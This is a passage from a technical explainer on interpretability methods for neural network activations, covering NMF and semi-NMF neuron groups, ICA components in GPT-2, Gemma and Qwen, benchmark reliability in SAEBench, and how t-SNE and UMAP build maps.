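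Barez and colleagues name another condition for uniqueness, separability, which they describe as each feature appearing in at least one sufficiently pure example. The two-feature layer contains a pure example of each feature, but t is still free, so pure examples alone do not make the factorisation unique. It becomes unique if the components must also be recorded activations, because only (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) can then reproduce all the others.

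They are also enough if each feature has a neuron that responds to nothing else. When S and W both have rank k, any other exact factorisation with k components consists of SQ and Q⁻¹W for some invertible matrix Q. A pure example is a row of S with a single non-zero entry, so SQ contains a multiple of the corresponding row of Q. If every feature has a pure example, Q can have no negative entries. By the same reasoning, if every feature has a separate neuron, Q⁻¹ can have no negative entries. When Q and Q⁻¹ are both non-negative, Q can only reorder and rescale the components. In the two-feature layer, the first feature has no separate neuron because a2 also uses its only neuron.

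The condition for this guarantee is sufficient but not necessary. However, the guarantee covers the cases where an interpreter needs the least help, because if every feature already had its own neuron, reading those neurons would reveal most of what NMF could find.

### Groups of neurons in image classifiers

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, used NMF to reduce the activations of InceptionV1 to few enough numbers for a person to take in. For one photograph, mixed4d, one of the network's middle layers, produces a 14 × 14 grid with 528 activations at each position, or about 103,000 numbers. They treated the 196 positions as the rows of X, so each component is a group of neurons, and its scores form a map of where in the image the group is active. With six groups, the maps and the neuron weights together contain 4,344 numbers.

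An accompanying notebook for Lucid, a software library for visualising networks, applies this to a photograph of a dog and a cat. It estimates each group's effect on a class by multiplying the group's part of the activations by the gradient of the class's output. Of the six groups, the two leftmost each raised the output for "Labrador retriever" by about 3.75 and slightly lowered the output for "tiger cat". The two rightmost raised the output for "tiger cat" by 1.2 and 0.8 and lowered the output for "Labrador retriever". These are linear estimates, which can differ from the effect of removing a group.

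In Olah and colleagues' experience, the NMF groups seemed more independent and more meaningful than groups from methods that allow negative numbers, though the NMF groups represented the activations less efficiently. They report no test of this impression. They also computed new groups for every image and advised against reusing one image's groups on another, so we cannot use a group's label to predict anything about new photographs.

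In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) made the components reusable. For a class such as "chain saw", they collect the images that the network assigns to that class, including misclassified ones, because they want to explain the network rather than the labels. They cut the images into crops, average each crop's activations over positions, and fit NMF to the averages. They can then score any new image on the same components using non-negative least squares. In a ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier, the components for "chain saw" seemed to represent the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

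People may recognise a component that the network hardly uses, so Fel and colleagues estimate each component's importance with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output depends on a given input. In one case, ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential components appeared to represent dirt and ski pants. Ski pants probably mattered because people often wear them to shovel snow.

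If a component is hard to interpret, CRAFT selects the 10% of crops with the highest scores on it and fits NMF again at an earlier layer, because later layers are thought to merge different concepts in preparation for separating the classes. To test whether the explanations are useful, Fel and colleagues asked people to predict the network's answers on unseen images. CRAFT significantly improved their predictions in two of three scenarios. This is stronger evidence than the impressions from 2018, but the experiment tested the full system, including the importance estimates and heat maps, so NMF may account for only part of the improvement.

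### Semi-NMF for language models

The MLPs of most language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, often with a gate, and their activations can be negative. Transforming the data can remove the negative values, but Barez and colleagues caution that this may distort the structure of the activations. Semi-NMF instead keeps the scores non-negative and allows the components to have negative entries. Each activation is still a sum of components without subtraction, although positive and negative entries in different components can cancel.

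The weaker constraint allows more solutions. In the two-feature layer, the components (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) now reproduce every activation with non-negative scores, so even the component along (1, 0) is no longer guaranteed.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to activations inside single MLP layers of three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Each entry in these activations belongs to one neuron, so a component is a weighted group of neurons. Multiplying the component by the MLP's output matrix gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream.

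They fitted 100, 200, 300 or 400 components by alternating between two updates. With the scores fixed, the components have a closed formula:

W ← (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹ SᵀX,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With the components fixed, the scores follow a multiplicative rule:

S ← S ⊙ √( ([XWᵀ]₊ + S[WWᵀ]₋) ⊘ ([XWᵀ]₋ + S[WWᵀ]₊) ).

Here [M]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M, and [M]₋ keeps the absolute values of its negative entries. Terms that raise a score are in the numerator, and terms that lower it are in the denominator. If there are no negative entries, the fraction reduces to the one in ordinary NMF.

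A winner-take-all step follows each round, keeping only the largest entries of each component by absolute value and setting the rest to zero. For Llama and Gemma, Shafran and colleagues kept the top 1%, or about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in one of Llama's MLP layers. For the smaller GPT-2, they kept 5%.

This step makes the components sparse, but not the scores. In the two-feature layer, keeping one neuron per component would recover the original neurons. In a layer with thousands of neurons the effect is milder, but the step still favours small groups of neurons over directions spread across the layer. Shafran and colleagues regard the link to specific neurons as an advantage over SAEs, which learn their directions from scratch. But an SAE trained on the same MLP activations also returns weighted combinations of neurons, so the difference is how many neurons each combination uses.

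They also compared three ways to choose the starting values in Llama. The fit took an average of 3,325 rounds to converge from random values and 1,484 from values chosen by k-means clustering, with large variation in both cases. The resulting components performed about equally well on average in the tests below, but two fits can have the same average score and contain different components.

### Detecting concepts in new sentences

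For the main experiments, Shafran and colleagues sampled 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. The 200 sentences probably contain a few thousand tokens, which would give a few thousand activations per layer.

GPT-4o-mini then described each component from the texts on which it scored highest. One component in Llama responded to forms of the word "resonate", another to implementing or establishing something, and a third to historical documentation. To test a description, the team generated five new sentences that fit it and five neutral ones. They computed the cosine similarity between the component and the activation at each token, which is the dot product divided by both lengths, and kept the highest value in each sentence. The concept-detection score is

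log(average for the fitting sentences / average for the neutral sentences).

A positive score means the component matches sentences about its concept better than neutral ones. More than 75% of the components had positive scores across the layers and models. In Llama, the average score ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, these scores correspond to ratios of about 20 and 1.6. Descriptions of components are therefore much less reliable guides to new text in the last layer than in the first.

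This test evaluates the components without using semi-NMF's own transform. Cosine similarity treats each component separately, so it is subject to the same interference as the dot product with a1. Scores from non-negative least squares might separate the sentences better or worse.

Shafran and colleagues compared the components with 100 randomly chosen latents per layer from large public SAEs, and with small SAEs of 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences. Semi-NMF did about as well as the public SAEs, sometimes better, and it outperformed the small ones. Neither comparison is entirely fair. The descriptions of the public latents came from Neuronpedia rather than from the prompts used for semi-NMF, and a poor description lowers the score of a good latent. The small SAEs were hard to train on so little data. Weak sparsity penalties made latents active too often, and strong ones left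 many never active, so the team trained 252 of these SAEs to find usable settings. The result suggests that semi-NMF works better on small datasets, but it doesn't show which method would do better with millions of activations.

### Steering

In the steering test, Shafran and colleagues amplified one component while the model continued the words "I think that". They set the amplification strength by how much it changed the model's predictions, using seven target values of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They tried both signs because a component might suppress its concept rather than promote it. With eight continuations per setting, this gave 112 texts per component.

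GPT-4o-mini graded each text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. A component's final score is the harmonic mean of the two grades at its best combination of strength and sign. This mean is low if either grade is low. The table gives the average scores for 100 components in Llama at three settings of the winner-take-all step.

| Neurons kept per component | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
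|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Components with fewer neurons were better for steering in every layer. For detection, however, keeping 10% of neurons gave higher average scores than keeping 1% in four of six layers, mostly by small margins.

The methods compared with semi-NMF were the two kinds of SAE and difference-in-means, a supervised method. For each concept, difference-in-means takes the average activation over 72 sentences that express it and subtracts the average over 72 neutral ones. Semi-NMF scored higher than the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means. Shafran and colleagues suggest that difference-in-means also picks up unrelated content that the 72 sentences happen to share.

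An unsupervised method matched a supervised one, which is notable, but the scores were low. The best average, 0.45, was less than a quarter of the maximum, even though it used the most favourable of 14 settings for each component. The standard deviation in that layer was 0.32, so some components steered much better than others.

Each unsupervised method finds its own concepts, so the methods were also steering towards different ones. A method would score higher if its concepts were easy to express in a short text. Difference-in-means offers a partial check, because the team fitted it to both the semi-NMF concepts and the SAE concepts.

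A more serious limitation concerns the later layers. There, GPT-4o-mini described each component from the tokens that the component's direction makes more or less likely when multiplied by the model's output vocabulary matrix, rather than from the texts that activate the component. The steering test then measured whether amplifying the component produced text that fits this description. Success shows that a direct effect on the vocabulary carries through to fluent text, but not that the component promotes the same concept that activates it.

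The tests also rely heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the sentences used for fitting, described the components and graded the steered texts, so its biases could affect several stages. Shafran and colleagues compared its grades with human judgments on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. With so few examples, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.67 and 0.88. The comparison supports the grading, but it did not test the descriptions or the choice of sentences.

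A survey by Barez and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, calls semi-NMF competitive with SAEs on small-scale evaluations but says that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. The experiments used at most 500 components, and extending the method to thousands is an open engineering problem.

### From single days to the week

CRAFT divides a broad component by going back to an earlier layer, whereas Shafran and colleagues merged narrow components within one layer. They applied semi-NMF to the fitted components themselves, with a smaller k each time, for example reducing 400 components to 200, then 100, then 50. They then adjusted all the levels together by gradient descent to reduce the error in reconstructing the original activations.

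This produced a hierarchy of components in GPT-2 Small when applied to 200 sentences about units of time. Components for single days merged into components for the middle and end of the week, and these merged into one for days in general. A "weekend" component responded to Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend".

The components for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. The team amplified these groups separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logits, the numbers from which the model computes each token's probability. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven day names, by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit, by between 0.5 and 4.5, and lowered nearly all the others. The exceptions were that Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's logit and Saturday's slightly raised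 Sunday's.

The neurons specific to each day are more informative than the shared core. A shared core would be expected to promote all the days, but the factorisation does not require Monday's remaining neurons to suppress Tuesday. However, the experiment covers only one family of concepts, which researchers already knew had a clear internal structure in GPT-2.

For a broader test, Shafran and colleagues fitted two levels, with 500 and 200 components, to 873 sentences about objects and their parts. They amplified each broad component and the narrow ones beneath it, and recorded which tokens became more likely. In Llama, the 50 tokens that a broad component promoted most included 46% of the leading tokens of its narrow components, compared with 5% for randomly paired components. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. Narrow components under the same broad one promoted almost entirely different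 tokens from each other.

Some of this overlap follows from the method, because the update for W makes each broad component a weighted combination of the narrow ones. Comparing against random pairs does not control for this. A better baseline would average groups of similar narrow components without semi-NMF and measure how many of those components' tokens the average promotes.

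## Independent component analysis on three language models

For the two-feature layer, PCA returned a1 + a2 and a1 − a2, and NMF left one of its two components undetermined. Unlike PCA and NMF, independent component analysis (ICA) uses the fact that the two features occur independently of each other. In practice, it searches for directions whose score distributions are as far as possible from a Gaussian, the bell curve.

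### Whitening, then rotation

ICA assumes that every activation is a linear mixture of independent sources:

x = m + A s.

Here m is the mean activation, the entries of s are the sources, and each column of A is the direction along which one source adds to the activation. In the two-feature layer, the columns of A point along a1 and a2. The researcher must work out both A and s from the activations alone.

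The first step, whitening, is PCA with one addition. It takes the scores on the first k principal components and divides each by its standard deviation:

z = K (x − m), with K = Λ_k^(−1/2) V_kᵀ,

where Λ_k is the diagonal matrix of the k largest eigenvalues. The entries of z are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. This stays true however we rotate z, so variances and correlations can't tell us which rotation is right. The second step chooses the rotation R that makes the scores s = R z least Gaussian. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) accordingly describes ICA after PCA as a rotation of the principal components.

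Non-Gaussian scores are a sensible target because adding independent variables together tends to produce a Gaussian, so a mixture of sources usually looks more Gaussian than the sources do. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, makes this exact using excess kurtosis. For a score with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis is the average of its fourth power, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a score that stays near its mean most of the time and is occasionally far from it. If the sources have variance 1 and the squares of the weights w_j add up to 1, then

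kurt(Σ w_j s_j) = Σ w_j⁴ kurt(s_j).

The fourth powers of the weights add to less than 1 unless one weight is ±1 and the rest are zero. A mixture therefore never has a larger absolute excess kurtosis than its most extreme source.

### ICA on the two-feature layer

A feature that is present with probability p, always at the same strength, has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is 5.11 for p = 0.1. Each PCA score mixes the two features with equal weight, so its excess kurtosis is half as large, 2.56. Rotating the whitened scores by 45 degrees maximizes the excess kurtosis.

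| Features present | Whitened PCA scores | ICA scores |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −0.47 and 0 | −0.33 and −0.33 |
| first only | 1.89 and 2.36 | 3 and −0.33 |
| second only | 1.89 and −2.36 | −0.33 and 3 |
| both | 4.24 and 0 | 3 and 3 |

Each ICA score now depends on only one feature. It is 3 when the feature is present and −0.33 when it is absent, instead of 1 and 0, because the scores have mean 0 and variance 1. The columns of A are 0.3 · a1 and 0.3 · a2, so ICA has recovered both features.

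The first score is (x1 − 0.75 · x2 − 0.1)/0.3, which measures the activation along (1, −0.75) rather than along a1. A dot product with a1 would also include 0.6 times the second feature, and its excess kurtosis is only 3.12. Each ICA component therefore has a reading direction, used to compute the score, and a writing direction, which the component adds to the activation in proportion to its score. The two directions are the same only when the features are at right angles.

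Rare features are easier for ICA to find. A feature with p = 0.01 has an excess kurtosis of 95, although its variance is so small that PCA would rank it low. At p = 0.21 the excess kurtosis is zero, so a search based on kurtosis can't detect the feature, even though a score with only two values is far from Gaussian. Forré gives a similar example with three values. Practical algorithms often use other measures of non-Gaussianity.

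### What ICA can identify

ICA cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. For example, multiplying a source by −2 and dividing its column of A by −2 leaves the activations unchanged. If the mixing matrix A is square and invertible, it is unique apart from the order, sign and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian, according to *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013).

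Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so ICA cannot recover their original directions. It can recover a single Gaussian source, because the other sources determine the remaining direction. In real activations, part of a layer may be close to Gaussian noise. ICA still returns as many components as the researcher asks for, and those that fall in the noise are arbitrary. A component with excess kurtosis near zero may be one of these.

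The whitened vector z has at most d entries, and rotating it doesn't change that number, so standard ICA returns at most d components and can't be overcomplete.

### Transform and inverse

Fitting ICA produces one matrix, U = R K. The transform and the inverse are

s = U (x − m) and x̂ = m + U⁺ s.

U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U, here V_k Λ_k^(1/2) Rᵀ. When k = d, it is the ordinary inverse, and x̂ equals the original activation exactly. When k < d, the rotation cancels to give U⁺U = V_k V_kᵀ, so x̂ is the same as the PCA reconstruction with k components.

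With the same number of components k, ICA spans the same subspace as the PCA used for whitening, so it has the same reconstruction error on every activation. ICA can improve on PCA only by choosing better axes within that subspace. Like PCA, it loses any feature whose direction whitening drops. The researcher has to choose k before fitting ICA because the rotation depends on the subspace.

Because ICA separates the two features, editing one no longer changes the other. When both features are present, lowering the first score from 3 to −0.33 turns (1.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.8), which is a2. Setting the score to zero instead leaves the first feature at its average strength of 0.1, because ICA scores are centred.

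### The FastICA algorithm

The usual way to find the rotation is FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999. For a single component, it starts from a random vector w of length 1 and repeats

w ← E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w,

rescaling w to length 1 each time. E denotes the average over the recorded activations, and g is the derivative of the chosen measure of non-Gaussianity.

With kurtosis as the measure, g(u) is u³ up to a constant, and in the two-feature layer each update cubes w's weights on the two features. Suppose the weights start at 0.8 and 0.6, so the ratio of the second to the first is 0.75. The ratio falls to 0.42 after one update, 0.075 after two and 0.0004 after three. A search that starts exactly on a PCA axis, where the ratio is 1, never moves. But even the smallest deviation from that axis grows, so a random start is enough.

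The parallel version of FastICA finds all the components together by updating every vector w and then making the vectors orthogonal again. FastICA commonly measures non-Gaussianity with log cosh instead of the fourth power, because log cosh grows only about linearly and so gives extreme scores less influence.

### Making FastICA converge on language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied the parallel version with log cosh to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They recorded a million residual-stream activations per layer at random positions in a public text collection, and fitted ICA to each layer separately. They also fitted it to the models' token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any context is added.

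FastICA normally stops when no component has changed direction by more than a small threshold since the last round, ignoring changes of sign. On GPT-2 Small's raw activations, only 2 of the 12 layers met this criterion within the maximum number of rounds. Liu and Han give two causes. Some tokens have activation vectors of enormous length, the same outliers that can dominate the first principal component. A few components also keep drifting or oscillating, so the layer doesn't meet the criterion even when nearly all the others have settled.

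They handle the long activations with row normalisation, which divides each activation by its length before centring and whitening. Because some components settle slowly, they accept a layer if the 95th percentile of the changes is below the threshold, and mark the components that have not settled as unstable. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed at three sample sizes.

| Activations | Raw, all components settled | Raw, 95% rule added | Normalised, all settled | Normalised, 95% rule added |
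|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

At a million activations, the two changes together raise the count from 2 to 10 and cut the total number of rounds from 3,492 to 2,741. If a layer still fails to converge, the researchers halve the number of components and fit again, down to a minimum of 16. Many layers converge with all d components, but some need fewer.

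The gain from 2 to 10 is also the largest in Liu and Han's results. At 100,000 activations, normalisation did not change the count, and raw activations did far better than at a million. This inconsistency suggests that whether a layer passes depends partly on chance.

Convergence is also weak evidence that the components are real. After whitening 1,000 activations from GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, we can find a direction along which a single typical activation accounts for about 77% of the variance. This direction is extremely non-Gaussian but meaningless. With a million activations, the share drops below 0.1%, so large samples matter even though ICA also converges on small ones.

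Row normalisation discards the activation's length. The inverse returns an activation of roughly length 1, so the researcher has to store the original length to restore the scale. Normalisation also disturbs the additive model. In the two-feature layer, the activation has length 1.79 when both features are active, so normalisation reduces each feature's strength from 1 to 0.56, and the presence of one feature weakens the other. In a layer with hundreds of active features, each one affects the length much less. Liu and Han accept these drawbacks because the normalised components did well in their later tests.

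Each round of FastICA takes about 2 · n · k² multiply-adds. For a million activations with 2,304 components, that is 10.6 trillion, twice as many as computing the covariance matrix takes. GPT-2 Small needed about 230 rounds per layer. With the same number of rounds, ICA on a layer of Gemma 2 2B would take roughly as much arithmetic as running the model on the million tokens to collect the activations. Training an SAE takes much more computation. The public SAEs for Gemma 2, called Gemma Scope, each used between 4 and 16 billion training tokens, which gives at least 4,000 times as many activations as in the ICA example.

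### What the components respond to

Earlier researchers had applied ICA to word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Yamagiwa and colleagues (2023) used it to look for geometric structure that different sets of embeddings share, and Musil and Mareček (2024) used an automated word-intrusion test to assess how interpretable the components were. Liu and Han found readable components in token embeddings too. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also scores high on a component for women and one for the letter Q, while "king" scores high on one for the letter K.

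They also audited a random sample of 150 converged components, 50 from each model. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, and its positive and negative sides may respond to different things, so the annotators labelled the side with the strongest score. They read the top examples, proposed a label, and wrote new prompts that should or should not activate the component.

Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert then wrote new pairs of prompts for those 127 and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. About a third of the sampled components responded to particular words, such as "after". Others responded to short phrases, citations, or a section header that repeats the pattern of an earlier one.

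One component in GPT-2 Small had the label "gaming language". It scored 21.5 on tactical advice from a multiplayer game and 0.16 on a sentence with the same structure about waiting for dinner guests. Another had the label "scientific research, citation", but the second expert found that it responded more narrowly to the full stop that ends a title in a list of references.

This is a careful procedure, since each label had to hold up against prompts written to disprove it. But the second expert saw the first label before testing it, which makes agreement more likely. The audit also has no comparison group, so we don't know how many SAE latents, principal components or random directions would have received a label from the same annotators.

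The full list of 150 audited components offers a partial substitute. Ten of them have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, so they are close to Gaussian. Only one of these ten has a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. This fits the theory that ICA has no basis for choosing between near-Gaussian directions.

A component's score at a given word depends only on the text up to and including that word. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 Small a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a river's edge. At the last occurrence, which refers to a river bank, finance components still ranked among the strongest. The text just before it mentions counters, accounts and vaults, and the words that make the meaning clear come afterwards.

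### Kurtosis and context

To measure how much text a component depends on, Liu and Han took its strongest examples and fed the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to eleven. They recorded the shortest stretch that returned the component to the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components that needed only the token itself dominated the early layers. Those that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

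Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. A component that responds to a single word is at or near zero on almost all tokens and large on a few, so its kurtosis is high. Sorting components by kurtosis will therefore put mostly single-word detectors at the top. These are also the easiest components to label, because the word appears in every top example. High kurtosis may therefore indicate that a component is easy to describe rather than important in the model.

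The team also compared the kurtosis of ICA components, random directions and the directions of public SAE latents. Random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions were clearly less Gaussian, and ICA components were the least Gaussian. The gap between ICA and SAEs is partly due to the comparison using reading directions for ICA but writing directions for the SAEs. In the two-feature layer, an SAE that had found a1 and a2 perfectly would score 3.12 on this measure, and ICA would score 5.11. The contrast between SAE and random directions is more informative, because SAEs are not trained to maximise kurtosis.

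### Two tests from SAEBench

Liu and Han used the benchmark suite in *SAEBench* by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) to test whether the components are useful for prediction and intervention.

Sparse probing tests whether a few components are enough to detect a known concept, such as the topic of a news article or the language of a text. The test averages each component's scores over the tokens of a text. From all the fitted components, it selects the k whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a simple linear classifier on those k scores and measures its accuracy on new texts. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 for classifiers that use the raw coordinates of the residual stream in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

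Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether different concepts depend on different components. The researcher trains one classifier per class, for example one for each of several professions. For each class they then set the N most relevant components to zero and compute

TPP = average drop in accuracy for the target class − average drop for the other classes.

A high value means that ablation damages the intended concept and leaves the others intact. After changing the scores, SAEBench adds back the original reconstruction error, so the activation changes only by the difference between the edited and original reconstructions.

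Liu and Han tested ICA on two layers of each model. They split each component into a positive and a negative side so that the scores would be non-negative, like an SAE's. In sparse probing, ICA did about as well as the public SAEs. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a sparse-coding method from 2025 that needs little training. On one layer of Gemma, it also beat smaller SAEs with dictionaries closer in size to ICA's.

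ICA's advantage over PCA is the most informative of these results. When both methods keep all d components, their scores contain the same information, apart from any effect of row normalisation, so ICA can outperform PCA only because its axes line up better with the concepts. A 2023 comparison had ranked ICA below SAEs, but according to Liu and Han it used scikit-learn's standard FastICA, which often fails to converge on these activations.

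On TPP, ICA scored higher than the public SAEs when N was small or moderate, but the SAEs matched or overtook it when N was large. Liu and Han point out that a large N covers a much larger share of ICA's compact basis than of an SAE's dictionary.

There is good reason to discount this second result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with different random seeds. At N = 50, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. For sparse probing with five latents, the average was 0.852 and the required difference was only 0.012.

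Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features, so he could measure how well each SAE recovered them. With N = 10, the TPP score had almost no correlation with recovery quality (−0.03). Sparse probing scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with recovery quality on most tasks. On real activations with N of 50 or more, the TPP score of every SAE he tested got worse during training. He recommends that researchers stop using the TPP test.

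The audit covered SAEs, not ICA, but it undermines any ranking that compares the two. Karvonen and colleagues had also noticed that TPP favoured SAEs with more than 400 latents active at a time, although 20 to 200 is typical. ICA scores are almost never exactly zero, so the same preference may have helped ICA. Liu and Han acknowledge Chanin's findings and advise readers not to rely on TPP alone. Their sparse-probing results deserve more weight.

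### ICA components next to SAE latents

If ICA and SAEs do about equally well at sparse probing, they may be finding the same directions. To check, Liu and Han found the SAE latent whose writing direction was closest to that of each ICA component. Most components had a moderately close match. Among the audited components, the median cosine similarity was about 0.43 in all three models, the best matches were around 0.7, and the worst were below 0.1. For Gemma, the closest of 16,000 random directions would match about as well as the worst, so those components have no counterpart in the SAE.

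When a component and a latent matched closely, they usually responded to the same text, so one label can be checked against the other. A Gemma component labelled "female-centered narrative" closely matched a latent that the Neuronpedia website described as encouragement. The latent scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's hobbies. Changing the subject to a man lowered the score to 77, and changing the hobbies to cars, football and video games lowered it to 41. Neither label seems quite right, since the hobbies affected the score more than the subject's gender did.

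The two methods also differ in how their scores vary along a sentence. The strongest SAE latents tended to peak at single tokens. A finance component from ICA stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The sparsity penalty probably explains the difference, because it adds to an SAE's training loss for every token on which a latent is active.

### Dependent features and crowded layers

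ICA's guarantee assumes that the sources are independent, but the features of a language model seldom are. For example, text about pigs is also text about animals, and legal terms appear together. Whitening makes the scores exactly uncorrelated on the fitted data, and the rotation keeps them uncorrelated, so ICA cannot correctly return both of two correlated features.

The error can be large. Suppose the features in the two-feature layer occur together in 5% of activations instead of 1%, while each is still present in 10%. Their correlation is then 0.44. The total excess kurtosis of the two scores is now 12.4 along the PCA axes and 10.6 after the 45-degree rotation that was previously best, so ICA based on kurtosis would return a1 + a2 and a1 − a2, the same mixtures as PCA. With log cosh the switch might come at a different correlation, but ICA would still return uncorrelated scores for correlated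 features.

Even so, most of the audited components had clear labels, so ICA must be finding something useful without strict independence. It may be finding sparse directions, since rare features have high kurtosis whether or not they are independent. A similar debate exists in neuroscience, where Daubechies and colleagues (2009) titled a study "Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence".

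The limit of d components is harder to avoid. If a layer of Gemma holds tens of thousands of features in superposition, ICA can return at most 2,304 directions, and some of these may blend several features. The limit is slightly looser than it appears because one component, having a positive and a negative side, can represent two features that point in opposite directions, as some did in the toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained. Overcomplete versions of ICA exist, but Liu and Han leave them for future work and present standard ICA as a first look that takes little compute and can show which layers are worth training an SAE on.

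All three models are small, with at most about two billion parameters. Larger models have wider layers, and the computation in each FastICA iteration grows with the square of the width. FastICA also needs more activations to rule out meaningless directions in wider layers. It failed to converge on some layers of these small models when run with a full set of components, and nobody has shown how often that would happen in a model many times larger.

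## t-SNE and UMAP maps of activations

t-SNE and UMAP give each activation a position on a map, usually two-dimensional, and are designed to keep activations that are close together in the layer close together on the map. Unlike PCA, NMF and ICA, they don't describe an activation as a weighted sum of directions. The map shows at a glance how thousands of activations group together, but it is hard to tell what a position on the map corresponds to in the network.

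### How t-SNE builds a map

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. The algorithm first converts distances between activations into weights. Seen from activation x_i, the weight of another activation x_j is

p_{j|i} = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{l≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_l‖² / 2σ_i²).

The weights seen from x_i add up to 1, and the width σ_i determines how quickly they fall with distance. Researchers choose the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the algorithm searches for the σ_i that gives each activation this perplexity. The perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of the weights in bits, so it is exactly 30 when 30 neighbours share the weight equally. Couplet, Lambert and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Parametric Neighbour Embedding* (2026) that low perplexities preserve small neighbourhoods and high ones preserve broader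 structure. The algorithm then combines the two weights for each pair into one, p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}) / 2n.

The weights on the map depend on the positions y_i and follow a different curve:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{a≠b} (1 + ‖y_a − y_b‖²)⁻¹.

t-SNE computes similarity on the map with the curve 1/(1 + r²), where r is the distance between two points. This curve falls more slowly than a Gaussian. Before normalisation, a Gaussian of width 1 drops to 0.01 at a distance of about 3, while the t-SNE curve reaches 0.01 at about 10. Moderately dissimilar activations can therefore lie far apart on the map, which leaves room for close neighbours.

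The loss compares the two sets of weights:

L = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

Gradient descent moves the points on the map to reduce the loss. Two points attract each other if p_ij is larger than q_ij and repel each other if it is smaller. The loss mainly penalises placing true neighbours far apart. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001 adds 0.023 to the loss. If we swap the two values, so that a distant pair lies close together on the map, the pair contributes −0.002. This mistake increases the total loss only because all the q_ij must add up to 1, so a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others.

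### How UMAP differs

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses only the k nearest neighbours of each activation. If d_ij is the distance from x_i to its neighbour x_j, and ρ_i is the distance from x_i to its nearest neighbour, the weight is

v_{j|i} = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i).

The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is. The algorithm chooses σ_i so that the weights add up to log₂ k, where k counts the activation itself as one of the neighbours. With k = 4 and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.62 and 0.38. Activations outside the k nearest get weight 0. The two weights for each pair combine as

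v_ij = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} − v_{j|i} · v_{i|j}.

On the map, a pair at distance r has the weight w_ij = 1 / (1 + a · r^(2b)). The loss is a cross-entropy that treats each weight as the probability of a link:

L = −Σ [ v_ij log w_ij + (1 − v_ij) log(1 − w_ij) ].

UMAP reduces this loss by sampling. It picks linked pairs of points in proportion to their weights, pulls each pair together, and pushes one point of the pair away from a few random points.

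According to the current documentation of the UMAP library, k is 15 by default, and larger values give a more global view. The minimum distance, 0.1 by default, controls how close together linked points can sit. The library fits a and b so that the map weight stays near 1 up to this distance and then decays. The minimum distance affects only the map, and lowering it produces tighter clumps from the same activations, so a clump's tightness is not evidence about the network.

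Finding the exact neighbours of a million activations with 2,304 entries each would take about 1.2 quadrillion multiply-adds, over 200 times as many as computing the covariance matrix for PCA. UMAP therefore uses an approximate search, and researchers often apply PCA first to reduce the number of entries. Exact t-SNE would also have to compare half a trillion pairs of points at every step, so practical versions approximate the repulsion between distant points.

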